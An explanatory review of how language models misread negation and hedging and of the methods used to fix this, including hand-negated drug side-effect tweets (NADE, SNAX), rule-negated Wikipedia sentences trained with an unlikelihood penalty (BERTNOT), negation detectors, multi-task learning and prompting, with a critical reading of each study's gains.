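# Training language models on artificially negated and hedged examples: methods, gains and failures of transfer

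## How models misread negation and hedging, and what added examples are meant to do

The sentence "The drug causes headaches" has a negated form, "The drug does not cause headaches", and a hedged form, "The drug may cause headaches". A reader who trusts the writer can list headaches as a side effect after reading the original sentence and should leave them off after reading the negated one. The hedged sentence justifies neither step, but someone who monitors drug safety would want to record it separately from the established effects as a reason to look further. Language models often give the same output for all three sentences. One way to address this is to create negated and hedged versions of existing sentences and train the model on those as well.

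*The BioScope corpus* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2008) notes that anyone coding medical reports who records a denied or merely suspected disease as a diagnosis risks a financial penalty. It advises that software which extracts facts from text should discard negated and hedged findings or show them separately.

### Cues, hedges and scope

Polarity is whether a sentence affirms or denies what it describes. A negation cue is a word or part of a word that signals denial, such as "not", "no", "never" or the "un-" in "unlucky". *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) describes a set of test questions with more than 200 different cues, including "refuse", "absence" and "a lack of". A hedge, which some papers call "speculation", is wording that lowers the certainty of a claim, such as "may" or "possibly". Lists of hedge words miss some cases. None of the usual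 hedge words appears in "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship", but the sentence still leaves the claim uncertain. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) takes this example from earlier work on scientific writing.

The scope of a negation cue or hedge is the part of the sentence it applies to. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed", in which "not" applies only to "for the first time". A program that reversed the whole sentence whenever it found "not" would wrongly conclude that she didn't feel betrayed.

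Scope can be ambiguous to human readers too. "There is no primary impairment of glucocorticoid metabolism in the asthmatics", from the texts that Vincze and colleagues (2008) annotated, can mean that there is no impairment at all, or that there is one and it is secondary. A claim can also fall within a cue's marked scope without being affected by the cue. *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2011) compared two annotations of the same 8,942 biomedical sentences. The BioScope annotators had given every cue the widest scope that the grammar allowed, while the Genia Event annotators had judged each biological event separately. Both treated an event as uncertain in 1,295 cases. In another 3,761 cases, the event lay within a hedge's scope, but the Genia annotators had not marked it as uncertain. Anyone who adds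 "may" to a long sentence therefore has to know which of its claims has become uncertain.

### The fill-in test and its successors

Most language models are trained in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from raw text by predicting missing or following words, and nobody has to supply the answers. In fine-tuning, which is shorter, developers train the model further for a particular purpose, often on examples labelled with the correct answer. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to fill in hidden words during pre-training.

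In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) gave BERT statements of fact with one word missing, then inserted a negation and compared its answers. BERT completed both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog", with almost the same confidence. It also completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly".

The beagle is one of the clearer cases. In the collection of commonsense statements it comes from, the larger BERT model ranked the same word first for 31 per cent of the pairs, although its rankings of the other candidates hardly changed. The test is also a little unfair, as Kassner and Schütze acknowledge, because the model cannot decline to answer.

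BERT is old and small by current standards, but greater size did not at first solve the problem. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports that scaling up had almost no effect on performance in inference tests built around negation. Recent models still make recognisably the same error as BERT. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked eight of them questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the plain question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates may overstate the problem in ordinary use, because people seldom ask such questions.

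### Why "not" carries so little weight

One explanation is that models represent words with opposite meanings in similar ways. A model stores each word as a vector, a list of numbers it learns from the words around it, and opposites appear in nearly the same surroundings. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that in a widely used set of word vectors, the nearest neighbour of "east" was "west", and the nearest neighbours of "expensive" included both "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

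The same problem appears when models represent whole sentences. A text encoder turns a text into a single vector (an embedding), which search engines and classifiers compare with others. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues used a strong encoder, MPNet, to measure how close several sentences were to "Global warming is real", on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, closer than the emphatic agreement "There is no doubt that global warming is real", which scored 0.78. The sentences are few and hand-picked, so they illustrate the problem but do not measure its extent.

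The other explanation concerns the training data, much of which comes from natural language inference (NLI). NLI is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". For example, "The drug causes headaches" entails "The drug may cause headaches" and contradicts "The drug does not cause headaches". If "The drug may cause headaches" is the premise and "The drug causes headaches" is the hypothesis, the correct label is neutral.

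*An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation* (Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2020) reports counts of negation in three NLI collections and in general English. Depending on the source, 9 to 30 per cent of the general English sentences contained a negation. Only 1.2 per cent did in SNLI, a large collection that starts from picture captions, because captions describe what is in the picture. In MNLI, which draws on ten genres, the share was 22.6 per cent, similar to general English.

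A collection can contain many negations that are of little use for training because the label does not depend on them. The same researchers read 100 negated pairs from each collection and checked whether removing the negation would change the correct label. It would not for 52 per cent of the negations in MNLI, 48 per cent in SNLI and 76 per cent in RTE, a smaller and older collection. For example, "A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton" entails that a man is doing things with a baton, whether or not he is wearing a shirt.

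Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, extended the count to eight more data sets. In QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a text answers a question, 97.7 per cent of the negations did not affect the correct label. A model trained on such data can ignore the word "not" with almost no loss of accuracy. RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, scored 0.92 out of 1 on the QNLI examples where the negation did not affect the label and 0.67 on those where it did.

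Scarcity cannot fully explain why models misread negation. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco found similar drops in performance on two data sets, although the share of negations that could be ignored without changing the answer was 45 per cent in one and 97 per cent in the other. Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences were too rare in pre-training, but their own experiment partly counts against this. They trained BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of negated and affirmed sentences, such as "x is not bad" and "x is good". The model memorised these sentences but was right on only about 20 per cent of the new ones it should have been able to infer. After fine-tuning on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly. Although the sentences were very simple, the result is a good argument for adding examples whose labels depend on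 the negation, rather than just more negated text.

Recent studies of the inner workings of models suggest that models do detect negation, but that other signals then outweigh it. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six openly downloadable models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", with one right and one wrong candidate for the next word. The models favoured the right word in 92 to 97 per cent of the prompts without negation but in only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated ones. Even so, adding the negation shifted the odds towards the right word in at least 95 per cent of the pairs. Components in the later layers were raising the odds of words merely associated with the topic, such as "frog" after "amphibian". When the researchers cut these components off from most of the prompt, accuracy on negated prompts rose for all six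 models, in the best case from 45 to 66 per cent. If this holds generally, models need to learn less from added examples than the BERT results implied, because training would mainly have to give more weight to a signal that is already present.

### Edits that change the label and edits that keep it

Augmentation means adding artificial or altered examples to a training set. These are usually made by editing a seed example, which is an original text with its label. Suppose the task is to flag sentences that report a side effect. "The drug causes headaches" has the label "yes". Changing it to "The drug does not cause headaches" changes the correct label to "no". The result is a counterfactual example, a seed example edited slightly so that its correct label changes. Replacing "drug" with "medicine" leaves the label at "yes". Changing the sentence to "The drug, which is not new, causes headaches"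 also leaves the label at "yes", even though it adds the word "not".

Label-changing edits guard against the model continuing to answer "yes" when the sentence has become a denial, an error that *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls obstinacy. Label-keeping edits guard against what the paper calls fickleness, where the model changes its answer though nothing relevant has changed. The "not new" sentence matters because if every added sentence with a "not" carries the label "no", the model can learn that "not" means "no" and never learn scope. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. NLI collections already have one between negation words and the contradiction label.

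The same distinction applies to testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed invariance tests, where an edit should leave the output unchanged, and directional tests, where it should move the output in a known direction. It also included short test sentences with known answers. In late 2019, three commercial programs that judge whether a text is favourable, from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, failed on 90 to 100 per cent of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

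Someone still has to label each edited example, because the edit alone often does not determine the label. "Two people are working on computers" entails "Two people are near the computers". Negating the hypothesis makes the pair a contradiction, but negating the premise makes it neutral, because people can be near a computer without working on it. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues therefore labelled all 4,500 of their negated pairs by hand. With hedges, the label also depends on the task. "The drug may cause headaches" could be labelled "yes" for a team that collects early warnings and "no" for a database of established effects.

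### How to judge a gain

Many experiments report precision, recall and F1, since accuracy alone can mislead when negation is rare. *Negated bio-events*, a study of negation in biomedical writing, uses 6,945 fragments of text, of which 447, or 6 per cent, are negative. A program that labelled every fragment affirmative would be right 94 per cent of the time but find no negation. The study describes a detector with a precision of 96 per cent, which is the share of the fragments it flagged that were negative. Its recall, the share of the negative fragments that it found, was 93 per cent. At those rates it would find about 416 of the 447 negative fragments and wrongly flag about 17 others. F1 combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here about 94.5 per cent, and is low if either one is low.

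A higher score after augmentation can mean several things. To tell them apart, it helps to know who or what wrote the examples, which label each new sentence received, and whether anyone checked that label. Human writers vary their wording but cost money. A fixed rule that puts "not" beside the main verb can produce millions of sentences, but they nearly all follow the same pattern. A language model falls somewhere between the two.

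A reported gain also depends on which texts the researchers used to measure it. If the test sentences come from the same source as the training sentences, or were generated by the same rule, the model may have learned only patterns specific to those sentences. An out-of-domain test, which uses texts from a different source, can still overstate the gain. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on negated questions from one collection and tested it on five others. With ordinary fine-tuning, the share of negated questions on which it dropped the original answer rose from 47 to 87 per cent in the five other collections. But the model had come to rely on a few stock replies. On held-out questions from the training collection, roughly 92 per cent of its answers within a category, such as cities, were identical. Where the question ruled out that stock reply, the share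 of changed answers fell from 34 to 19 per cent.

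## Hand-written negated and hedged tweets for finding drug side effects

Clinical trials cannot reveal every side effect of a drug, so drug companies and regulators keep collecting reports after it goes on sale. *Increasing Adverse Drug Events extraction robustness on social media* (Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of the side effects patients complain about never reach this monitoring system. Many patients describe them online, though, and researchers have written programs to find those posts. *Detecting Adverse Drug Events in Social Media* (Guellil, Berrachedi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 studies of such programs. Of these studies, 78 per cent used Twitter posts, and more than 60 per cent of the approaches used BERT or a related model.

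Some of these programs only detect whether a post mentions a side effect. Extraction programs also mark the words that describe it, by labeling each word as the beginning of a side effect, the inside of one, or neither. In "This drug gives me a dry mouth", they should label "dry" as the beginning, "mouth" as the inside and every other word as neither.

A program that looks for drug side effects in tweets should mark nothing when the writer denies the side effect. One real tweet includes the words "Metoprolol is NOT known to cause hypokalemia", so marking "hypokalemia" (low potassium) as a side effect of this heart drug would be a false positive. In *NADE*, Scaboro, Portelli and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent such errors by adding hand-negated tweets to the training data. In 2022 the group added hedged tweets and named the larger collection SNAX.

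### Why false alarms matter more here

Scaboro and colleagues argue that false positives are worse than missed cases when a program scans large numbers of tweets, although the reverse is usually true in medicine. If the program misses one person's "no sleep", it will probably catch "lack of sleep" or "sleepless night" from somebody else, whereas an expert has to spend time on every false positive. They do not apply this argument to the records of a single patient, where nobody else's report can make up for a miss. The argument is also weaker for rare side effects, which may appear in only a few tweets, and finding rare effects is one of the reasons they give for monitoring.

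It is less clear that hedged side effects should be discarded. One of the hedged tweets in SNAX reports that the US Food and Drug Administration is investigating a "possible link" between the diabetes drug saxagliptin and heart failure. This is an early warning, but SNAX has no label for an uncertain side effect, so the correct output is to mark nothing, as with a denial. Some text encoders are instead trained to group a hedged sentence with the affirmed one.

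### Writing and checking the tweets

The raw material came from SMM4H, a yearly competition in mining social media for health information, whose organisers publish labelled tweets. Four volunteers rewrote 260 tweets that reported a side effect. Two were graduate students in computer science and artificial intelligence, and two were PhDs in natural language processing. They changed as little as possible, usually by adding a cue, but could rewrite more where a cue alone did not work. One very short tweet about quetiapine, an antipsychotic, went through these three forms:

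- original: "#restlesslegs #quetiapine"
- negated: "no #restlesslegs for me on #quetiapine"
- hedged: "really possible #restlesslegs with #quetiapine?"

Other tweets were harder to rewrite. One writer complained, "i'm not sleeping!" The side effect already contains a "not", so a fixed rule that inserts another would produce nonsense. The volunteer negated it as "there's no way I'm not sleeping, gnight!" The hedged version, "probably i'm not going to sleep!", works less well because it also moves the sleeplessness from the present to the coming night.

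Each volunteer reviewed the others' tweets and suggested changes to any that seemed ambiguous or unnatural, or that failed to deny or hedge the side effect. If they could not agree, they dropped the tweet. They dropped 33 of the 260 hedged tweets but only 9 of the 260 negated ones, evidently because tweets were harder to hedge convincingly than to negate. That left 227 hedged and 251 negated tweets for training, compared with the 253 negated tweets kept in the earlier NADE collection.

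For testing, the volunteers looked for real denials and hedges. In NADE, Scaboro and colleagues started from 24,857 tweets that the competition organisers had labelled as free of side effects, and kept the 3,897 that contained a negation cue from a fixed list. The volunteers read all of these and rejected tweets such as "But I'm not on adderall and I am feasting", where the "not" applies to taking the drug. All four volunteers agreed on only 73 tweets. A similar search for SNAX produced 73 hedged tweets. These searches could not find denials or hedges whose wording was missing from the lists, so the test does not measure how models handle unusual cues.

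The SNAX test set also contains far more negation than an ordinary stream of tweets. Of its 540 tweets, 73 (13.5 per cent) are negated and another 73 are hedged. MacPhail, Harbecke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates*, checked a random sample of 1,000 tweets from largely the same competition data and found only one case of the kind of negation they were looking for. A method that removes most errors on negated tweets will therefore raise precision much less in everyday use than on this test.

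### What the added tweets changed

Scaboro and colleagues fine-tuned four models of the BERT family on 846 tweets with side effects and 778 without, then repeated the training with the negated tweets, the hedged tweets or both added. They counted each wrongly marked phrase as a false positive, so one tweet can contribute several. If the model marks only part of a side effect, the match counts as half correct. The table gives the averages for EnDR-BERT, one of the best models in the 2020 competition.

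| Added training tweets | False positives on negated tweets | False positives on hedged tweets | False positives on tweets with no side effect | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6 | 46.2 | 45.0 | 49.87 | 72.86 | 59.21 |
| 251 negated | 15.2 | 41.0 | 33.6 | 58.02 | 68.69 | 62.90 |
| 227 hedged | 51.6 | 16.2 | 29.6 | 56.85 | 70.55 | 62.93 |
| Both | 15.4 | 22.0 | 30.0 | 61.67 | 68.41 | 64.83 |

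With the negated examples, false positives on negated tweets fell by three quarters, from 60.6 to 15.2. For the other three models, they fell by 50 to 69 per cent. This is a large effect for 251 short texts, and it appeared on real denials that the volunteers had not written. With both negated and hedged examples, EnDR-BERT gained almost 12 points of precision and lost about 4.5 points of recall, so F1 rose from 59.21 to 64.83.

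Training on one kind of example did little for the other kind. Hedged examples alone lowered EnDR-BERT's false positives on negated tweets only from 60.6 to 51.6, and negated examples alone lowered those on hedged tweets only from 46.2 to 41.0. Even these small improvements may have nothing to do with negation or hedging. The simplest explanation is that the models became less likely to mark anything as a side effect. After training on hedged examples, EnDR-BERT's false positives fell by 34 per cent on ordinary tweets with no side effect, but by only 15 per cent on negated tweets. After training on negated examples, they fell by 25 per cent on ordinary tweets and 11 per cent on hedged ones. The same pattern holds for all four models with both kinds of training.

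The models may have learned to mark fewer side effects in general, because none of the added tweets contains one to mark. Adding both kinds of tweet lowered the share of training tweets with a side effect from 52 per cent to 40 per cent. This would also help to explain the loss of recall. But it cannot explain the main result, because a general tendency to mark fewer side effects would not cut errors on negated tweets by 75 per cent while cutting those on hedged tweets by 11 per cent.

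### How many examples it took

For NADE, Scaboro and colleagues added the negated tweets in steps, which shows how the improvement depends on how many were added. The table shows false positives on the 73 real negated tweets.

| Negated tweets added | BERT | PubMedBERT | SpanBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4 | 67.4 | 100.8 |
| 50 | 69.0 | 57.0 | 79.2 |
| 100 | 69.0 | 40.4 | 95.4 |
| 150 | 42.4 | 29.6 | 59.2 |
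| 200 | 29.0 | 22.2 | 51.6 |
| 253 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 65.2 |

BERT barely changed with the first 100 examples and then improved quickly. PubMedBERT, a version trained on biomedical papers, improved at every step. Its errors were levelling off by the end, while BERT's were still falling, so more examples might have helped BERT. SpanBERT got worse at two steps.

Adding more examples also lowered recall. With 100 negated tweets, PubMedBERT's F1 rose from 59.47 to 62.72, and its recall fell by less than a point. With all 253, F1 was only slightly higher, at 63.20, but recall had dropped by four points. Someone for whom missing side effects is a serious problem might do better to stop at 100.

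A larger training set can improve a model whatever the added examples contain. To rule this out, Scaboro and colleagues added 100 ordinary tweets without side effects in a preliminary experiment, and no model's performance changed. This is good evidence that PubMedBERT's gains did not come from the larger training set alone, because 100 negated tweets had cut its errors on negated tweets by 40 per cent. The evidence is weaker for BERT, which had hardly improved with 100 negated tweets either. A control with about 250 ordinary tweets would have settled whether size alone explained the gains.

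### Are both kinds together always better?

Scaboro and colleagues' own results don't fully support their conclusion that adding both kinds of examples "has only positive effects" on everything they measured. SpanBERT's F1 was 55.84 with both kinds, lower than with negated examples alone (58.51) or hedged examples alone (57.30). With both kinds, it also made more false positives on negated tweets than with negated examples alone (60.5 against 44.8), and more on hedged tweets than with hedged examples alone (40.8 against 30.0).

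SpanBERT's results are noisy, so this may not be a real conflict between the two kinds of examples. After training on nearly the same set of negated tweets, it produced 65.2 false positives on negated tweets in the NADE experiment and 44.8 in the SNAX experiment. Some of its SNAX runs also seem to be missing. The SNAX figures are supposed to be averages over five runs, but five whole numbers cannot average 90.3 or 60.5, two of SpanBERT's reported counts.

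Adding both kinds of examples had drawbacks for the other models too. EnDR-BERT made 22.0 false positives on hedged tweets with both kinds, compared with 16.2 with hedged examples alone. All four models had lower recall with both kinds than with hedged examples alone. PubMedBERT's recall fell from 70.21 without any added tweets to 59.45 with both kinds, which is hard to reconcile with the description of the loss as "minimal". Still, three of the four models had their best F1 with both. Adding both is a sensible default for a team that mainly wants fewer false positives, but the team should check the result for its own model.

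### How far the improvement carries

The training and test tweets came from the same competition, so the test was in-domain. The same four people also wrote the training examples and chose the test tweets, so any quirk in what they counted as a denial would affect both. The test shows that the models could apply what they learned from invented denials to real ones, but not how well they would do on forum posts, patient reviews or doctors' notes.

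MacPhail and colleagues included 246 of the NADE tweets in a training set, where they made up about 1 per cent of the total. They fine-tuned two models to classify tweets and tested them on sentences built from 99 hand-made templates, which covered four abilities, including handling negation and the order of events. One negation example, "I am taking zoloft without suffering from acid reflux", denies the side effect. Another, "That's not true, I took zoloft and encountered Insomnia", contains a negation but still reports a side effect. The two models differed on some of the abilities even though their scores on ordinary held-out tweets were very similar. Both models were trained on the NADE tweets, so the experiment cannot show what those tweets contributed.

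Templates like the second one would be a useful test for SNAX too. For every negated tweet that the volunteers added, the correct output is to mark nothing, so a model could learn a spurious correlation between negation and the absence of side effects. The original tweets offer some protection, since people do use negation to report side effects, as in "i'm not sleeping!" But the volunteers wrote no examples in which the side effect remained after they added a negation.

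### Discarding predictions with a separate detector

A developer can also leave the extraction model unchanged and add a separate negation detector. The extraction model marks the set *A*(*t*) of possible side effects in tweet *t*, and the detector marks the set *N*(*t*) of negation scopes, the stretches of text that each cue negates. The combined system discards any side effect that overlaps a scope, which leaves {*a* ∈ *A*(*t*) : *a* ∩ *n* = ∅ for every *n* ∈ *N*(*t*)}. A hedge detector works the same way.

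Scaboro and colleagues tried two negation detectors and two hedge detectors. For negation, they used NegEx, a set of text patterns that other researchers had designed for clinical notes, and a BERT model that they fine-tuned on 3,190 sentences from BioScope. For hedges, they built a pattern-based detector from the hedges in BioScope and fine-tuned another BERT model to find the scope of hedges.

On negated tweets, NegEx cut EnDR-BERT's false positives from 60.6 to 15.8, about as much as the added examples did (15.2). But recall fell to 65.36, compared with 68.69 with the examples, and F1 stayed close to its starting value of 59.21. Scaboro and colleagues had explained this loss of recall in the NADE paper. In "After taking this drug I cannot sleep anymore", the negation is part of the side effect, so a detector that removes everything negated removes a true report.

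The hedge detectors removed even more errors but also did more damage. The BERT-based one reduced EnDR-BERT's false positives on hedged tweets from 46.2 to 5.8, compared with 16.2 from training on hedged examples. However, recall fell by 13 points, to 59.48, and F1 was slightly lower than without a detector. The wide scopes marked in BioScope may partly explain this, since a detector trained on them will tend to discard claims that are near a hedge but not in doubt.

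Using both BERT-based detectors on a model trained with both kinds of examples gave the fewest false positives. For EnDR-BERT, the total fell from 189.8 to 53.6 and precision reached 67.66, but recall was only 52.37 and F1 returned to its starting level of 59.00. Scaboro and colleagues advise against this combination for anyone who needs high recall. One practical advantage of the detectors is that nobody has to write new tweets. The NegEx patterns already existed, and a team can add them to a finished model without retraining it.

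### Learning negation as a second task

Moore and Barnes (2020), in *Multi-task Learning of Negation and Speculation for Targeted Sentiment Classification*, tried to teach a model about negation without altering any of the examples for its main task. The model had to identify what a reviewer was judging and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. In "this is good, inexpensive sushi", the opinion is positive. Adding "not" before "good" makes it negative, and starting the sentence with "I'm not sure if" makes it neutral. Hedged and negated statements therefore have different correct answers in this task, a difference SNAX does not allow for.

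Moore and Barnes used altered sentences only for development and testing. They inserted negation cues and hedges into laptop and restaurant reviews, kept the reviews that already contained them, and relabelled the opinions by hand. The final test sets had 1,221 negated and 608 hedged sentences. Models trained on the ordinary reviews still found what an opinion was about, such as the sushi, but misjudged the opinion itself. Their F1 scores were on average 24 points lower on the negated sentences than on the original test set, and 25 points lower on the hedged ones.

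In the multi-task training, the model alternated between two tasks. It first went through a collection of texts, marking negation cues and their scope, and then through the reviews, judging opinions. Both tasks shared the model's lower layer, so what that layer learned about negation was available for judging opinions. Moore and Barnes took the negation annotations from Conan Doyle stories and a separate collection of reviews. They used the same method for hedges, with annotations from the separate review collection.

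The benefit was smaller when the model started from a pre-trained language model. One version started with GloVe, a set of word vectors that don't change with context. Learning to mark negation raised its F1 on negated sentences by an average of 3.8 points, while learning to mark hedges raised its F1 on hedged sentences by only 0.5. The other version started from a language model pre-trained on millions of sentences, mostly from reviews of the same kind. Even without a second task, the pre-training raised F1 by 9.6 points on negated sentences and 3.7 on hedged ones. After this pre-training, learning to mark negation added less than a point on average, and learning to mark hedges slightly lowered the score on hedged sentences.

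As with the tweets, learning to handle either negation or hedging hardly helped with the other. In the GloVe version, learning to mark negation changed the scores on hedged sentences by between −1.2 and +1.3 points, and the average change was close to zero.

These results cannot be compared directly with those for the tweets, because the tasks, models and test sentences all differ. Still, they make multi-task training look less promising for a model with extensive pre-training, such as BERT. The 251 negated tweets greatly improved models that already had such pre-training. One likely reason is that the tweets show what a denial means for the task, whereas a model trained to mark the scope of negation still has to infer this.

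### Instructions instead of examples

A developer doing the same job now may not need to train a model. *AskGLP1* (Xue, Somani and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to collect side effects of weight-loss and diabetes drugs such as Ozempic from Reddit posts. Its written instructions tell the model to leave out symptoms that the writer denies, fears, only imagines or is not sure come from the drug. It added no negated or hedged training examples. On a sample of posts checked by people, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.78.

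Those figures are much higher than EnDR-BERT's, but the test was easier in some respects. Xue and colleagues had filtered out short posts and most posts that did not describe personal experience with a drug, and they did not deliberately include many denials and hedges, as SNAX does. The overall scores also don't show how many of the remaining errors involve a denied symptom. Running GPT-6 Luna on the 73 negated and 73 hedged tweets from SNAX would be an easy way to test whether instructions can now replace the hand-written examples.

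## Negated Wikipedia sentences with a penalty on the wrong word

Volunteers wrote the negated tweets by hand. In *Understanding by Understanding Not*, Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021) instead wrote a program that negates sentences by fixed rules. They ran it on Wikipedia and trained BERT on the output, calling the resulting model BERTNOT. This training came before any fine-tuning, so that what BERT learned about negation might help with every later task.

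### Negating a sentence by rule

The program works through each sentence in four steps. For "Many fonts then made the right leg vertical", they are:

1. A parser called Stanza identifies the form of each word and works out which word depends on which. "Made" is a verb in the past tense, "fonts" is its subject and "leg" is its object. The result is a tree with the main verb at the top.
2. The program compares the tree with a list of patterns. This one fits a pattern for verbs in the simple past.
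3. Each pattern comes with instructions to move, insert or replace words, or to reduce a word to its dictionary form. Here the program inserts "did not" and changes "made" to "make".
4. The pattern also picks out one word that the training will later penalise, in this case "leg".

The output is "Many fonts then did not make the right leg vertical." Some patterns remove a negation instead. In "Nowhere in his confession did he mention the Monteagle letter", the program deletes "nowhere" and moves "did", so the sentence now means that he did mention the letter.

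Hosseini and colleagues checked the patterns on 930 random Wikipedia sentences, and all but 31 matched at least one pattern. Two patterns accounted for 610 of the sentences, so the output is less varied than the coverage might suggest. A native English speaker reviewed 100 negated sentences and judged 94 correct. The mistakes the paper lists are wrong verb forms, such as "did not sank".

A negated sentence can also be good English and still not contradict the original. The program turned "The latter may occur implicitly" into "The latter may not occur implicitly", which Hosseini and colleagues do not list as a mistake. But because "may" is a hedge here, both sentences can be true, so the training penalised a word that was not wrong.

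### Why the affirmative sentence comes first

Hiding a word in a negated sentence and penalising BERT for restoring it is a problem because the sentence on its own usually gives no sign of being false. For example, the program produced "He did not advocate navigational improvements on the Sangamon River." The sentence doesn't identify "he", and it is true of most people, so a penalty on "improvements" would train BERT against a word that fits. Using only well-known facts would avoid this, but it would rule out most of Wikipedia.

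The solution was to put the original sentence in front of the negated one:

- "Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___."

If the affirmative sentence is true, "soul" cannot fill the blank in the negated one. It no longer matters whether humans have souls or what BERT has learned about them. The two sentences are in effect an NLI contradiction, labeled by the rule rather than by hand.

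Other training pairs repeated the original sentence without negating it, as in "Humans have a rational soul. Humans have a rational ___." Here "soul" is a good answer. Without such pairs, BERT could have learned never to repeat a word from the previous sentence, regardless of whether "not" was present.

### The penalty on the wrong word

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. In ordinary fill-in training, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the right word. Hosseini and colleagues used the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the probability of a wrong word. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced this loss in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop language models from repeating themselves. In their tests, 43 per cent of the short word sequences in a model's text were repeats, compared with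 0.5 per cent in human text, so they penalised words that had already appeared. In BERTNOT, the penalty applies only to the word that the affirmative sentence makes wrong in the negated one.

| Probability *p* of the wrong word | Loss, −log(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 |

The penalty almost disappears once the wrong word has become unlikely. It is about 45 times as large for a confident wrong answer as for one to which the model gives a probability of only 5 per cent.

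The loss penalises the wrong word but does not specify which word should replace it. A model like BERT scores every word it could use and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The penalty lowers the wrong word's score in proportion to *p*. It raises the score of every other word *i* in proportion to *p* × *pᵢ* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *pᵢ* is that word's current probability. Scores therefore rise most for the other words that were already most likely, whether or not they make sense after "not".

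### Keeping the old predictions

A penalty like this could damage what BERT had already learned. For the pairs without a negation, Hosseini and colleagues therefore used another loss, which compares the new model's probabilities with those of the original BERT:

D = Σ *q*(*w*) log [*q*(*w*) ÷ *p*(*w*)]

Here *q*(*w*) is the probability that the original BERT gave to word *w*, *p*(*w*) is the new model's probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The researchers also applied it to ordinary Wikipedia sentences to guard against catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new erases earlier abilities. Training made five passes over 20,000 examples for each loss.

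### Results on negated facts

The main test was Kassner and Schütze's fill-in test, which takes its original statements from the LAMA collection. In LAMA, T-REx holds facts from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia; Google-RE covers births and deaths; ConceptNet covers common sense; and SQuAD supplies 305 reworded quiz-style questions. BERTNOT had not trained on any of these statements.

A model makes an error on the negated version when its top prediction is the word that correctly completes the original statement. The table gives the error rates for BERT, BERTNOT and two partial versions of the training.

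| Training | SQuAD | ConceptNet | T-REx | Google-RE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BERT) | 8.61 | 2.24 | 21.42 | 3.76 |
| Old predictions kept, no penalty | 4.97 | 1.19 | 21.77 | 3.99 |
| Penalty, but no affirmative sentence in front | 5.96 | 1.34 | 21.54 | 3.73 |
| Full method (BERTNOT) | 2.10 | 0.73 | 11.86 | 1.10 |

The full method cut errors by nearly half on T-REx and by about three quarters on SQuAD. BERTNOT recalled facts about as well as BERT. On the original T-REx statements, its first choice was right 29.25 per cent of the time, compared with 29.10 per cent for BERT. The differences on the other three sources were also under half a percentage point.

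When parts of the training were removed, errors on T-REx and Google-RE fell only if both the penalty and the affirmative sentence remained, which is good evidence for the reasoning behind the paired sentences. On SQuAD and ConceptNet, more than half of the improvement appeared without the penalty, so learning about negation cannot explain all of it.

The 4 per cent error rate in the abstract is an unweighted average over the four sources. About four fifths of the statements come from T-REx, where the rate was almost 12 per cent. Even that rate understates the problem, because BERT could recall fewer than a third of the T-REx facts, and a model can rarely repeat a correct answer it can't recall. If the errors were mainly on facts BERT could recall, BERT repeated the answer for about 74 per cent of those facts and BERTNOT for about 41 per cent.

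The method did not carry over easily to the larger version of BERT. With the same learning rate (which controls how much each training step changes the model), errors on negated statements from all four sources rose slightly. A rate ten times higher reduced these errors, but the model then recalled fewer facts. On the original SQuAD statements, for example, its accuracy dropped from 16.83 to 11.55 per cent. Hosseini and colleagues thought more tuning might help.

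### Why a low error rate is weak evidence

Almost any completion of a negated statement counts as correct. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) point out in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* that only a few words can complete "A robin is a", while a huge number can complete "A robin is not a". Rezaei and Blanco, who later compared their own pre-training with BERTNOT, note that an error rate of zero "only requires a model to behave randomly" when there is a negation. BERTNOT's recall of facts stayed intact on the original statements, but these contain no negation, so the result does not rule out random behavior on negated ones.

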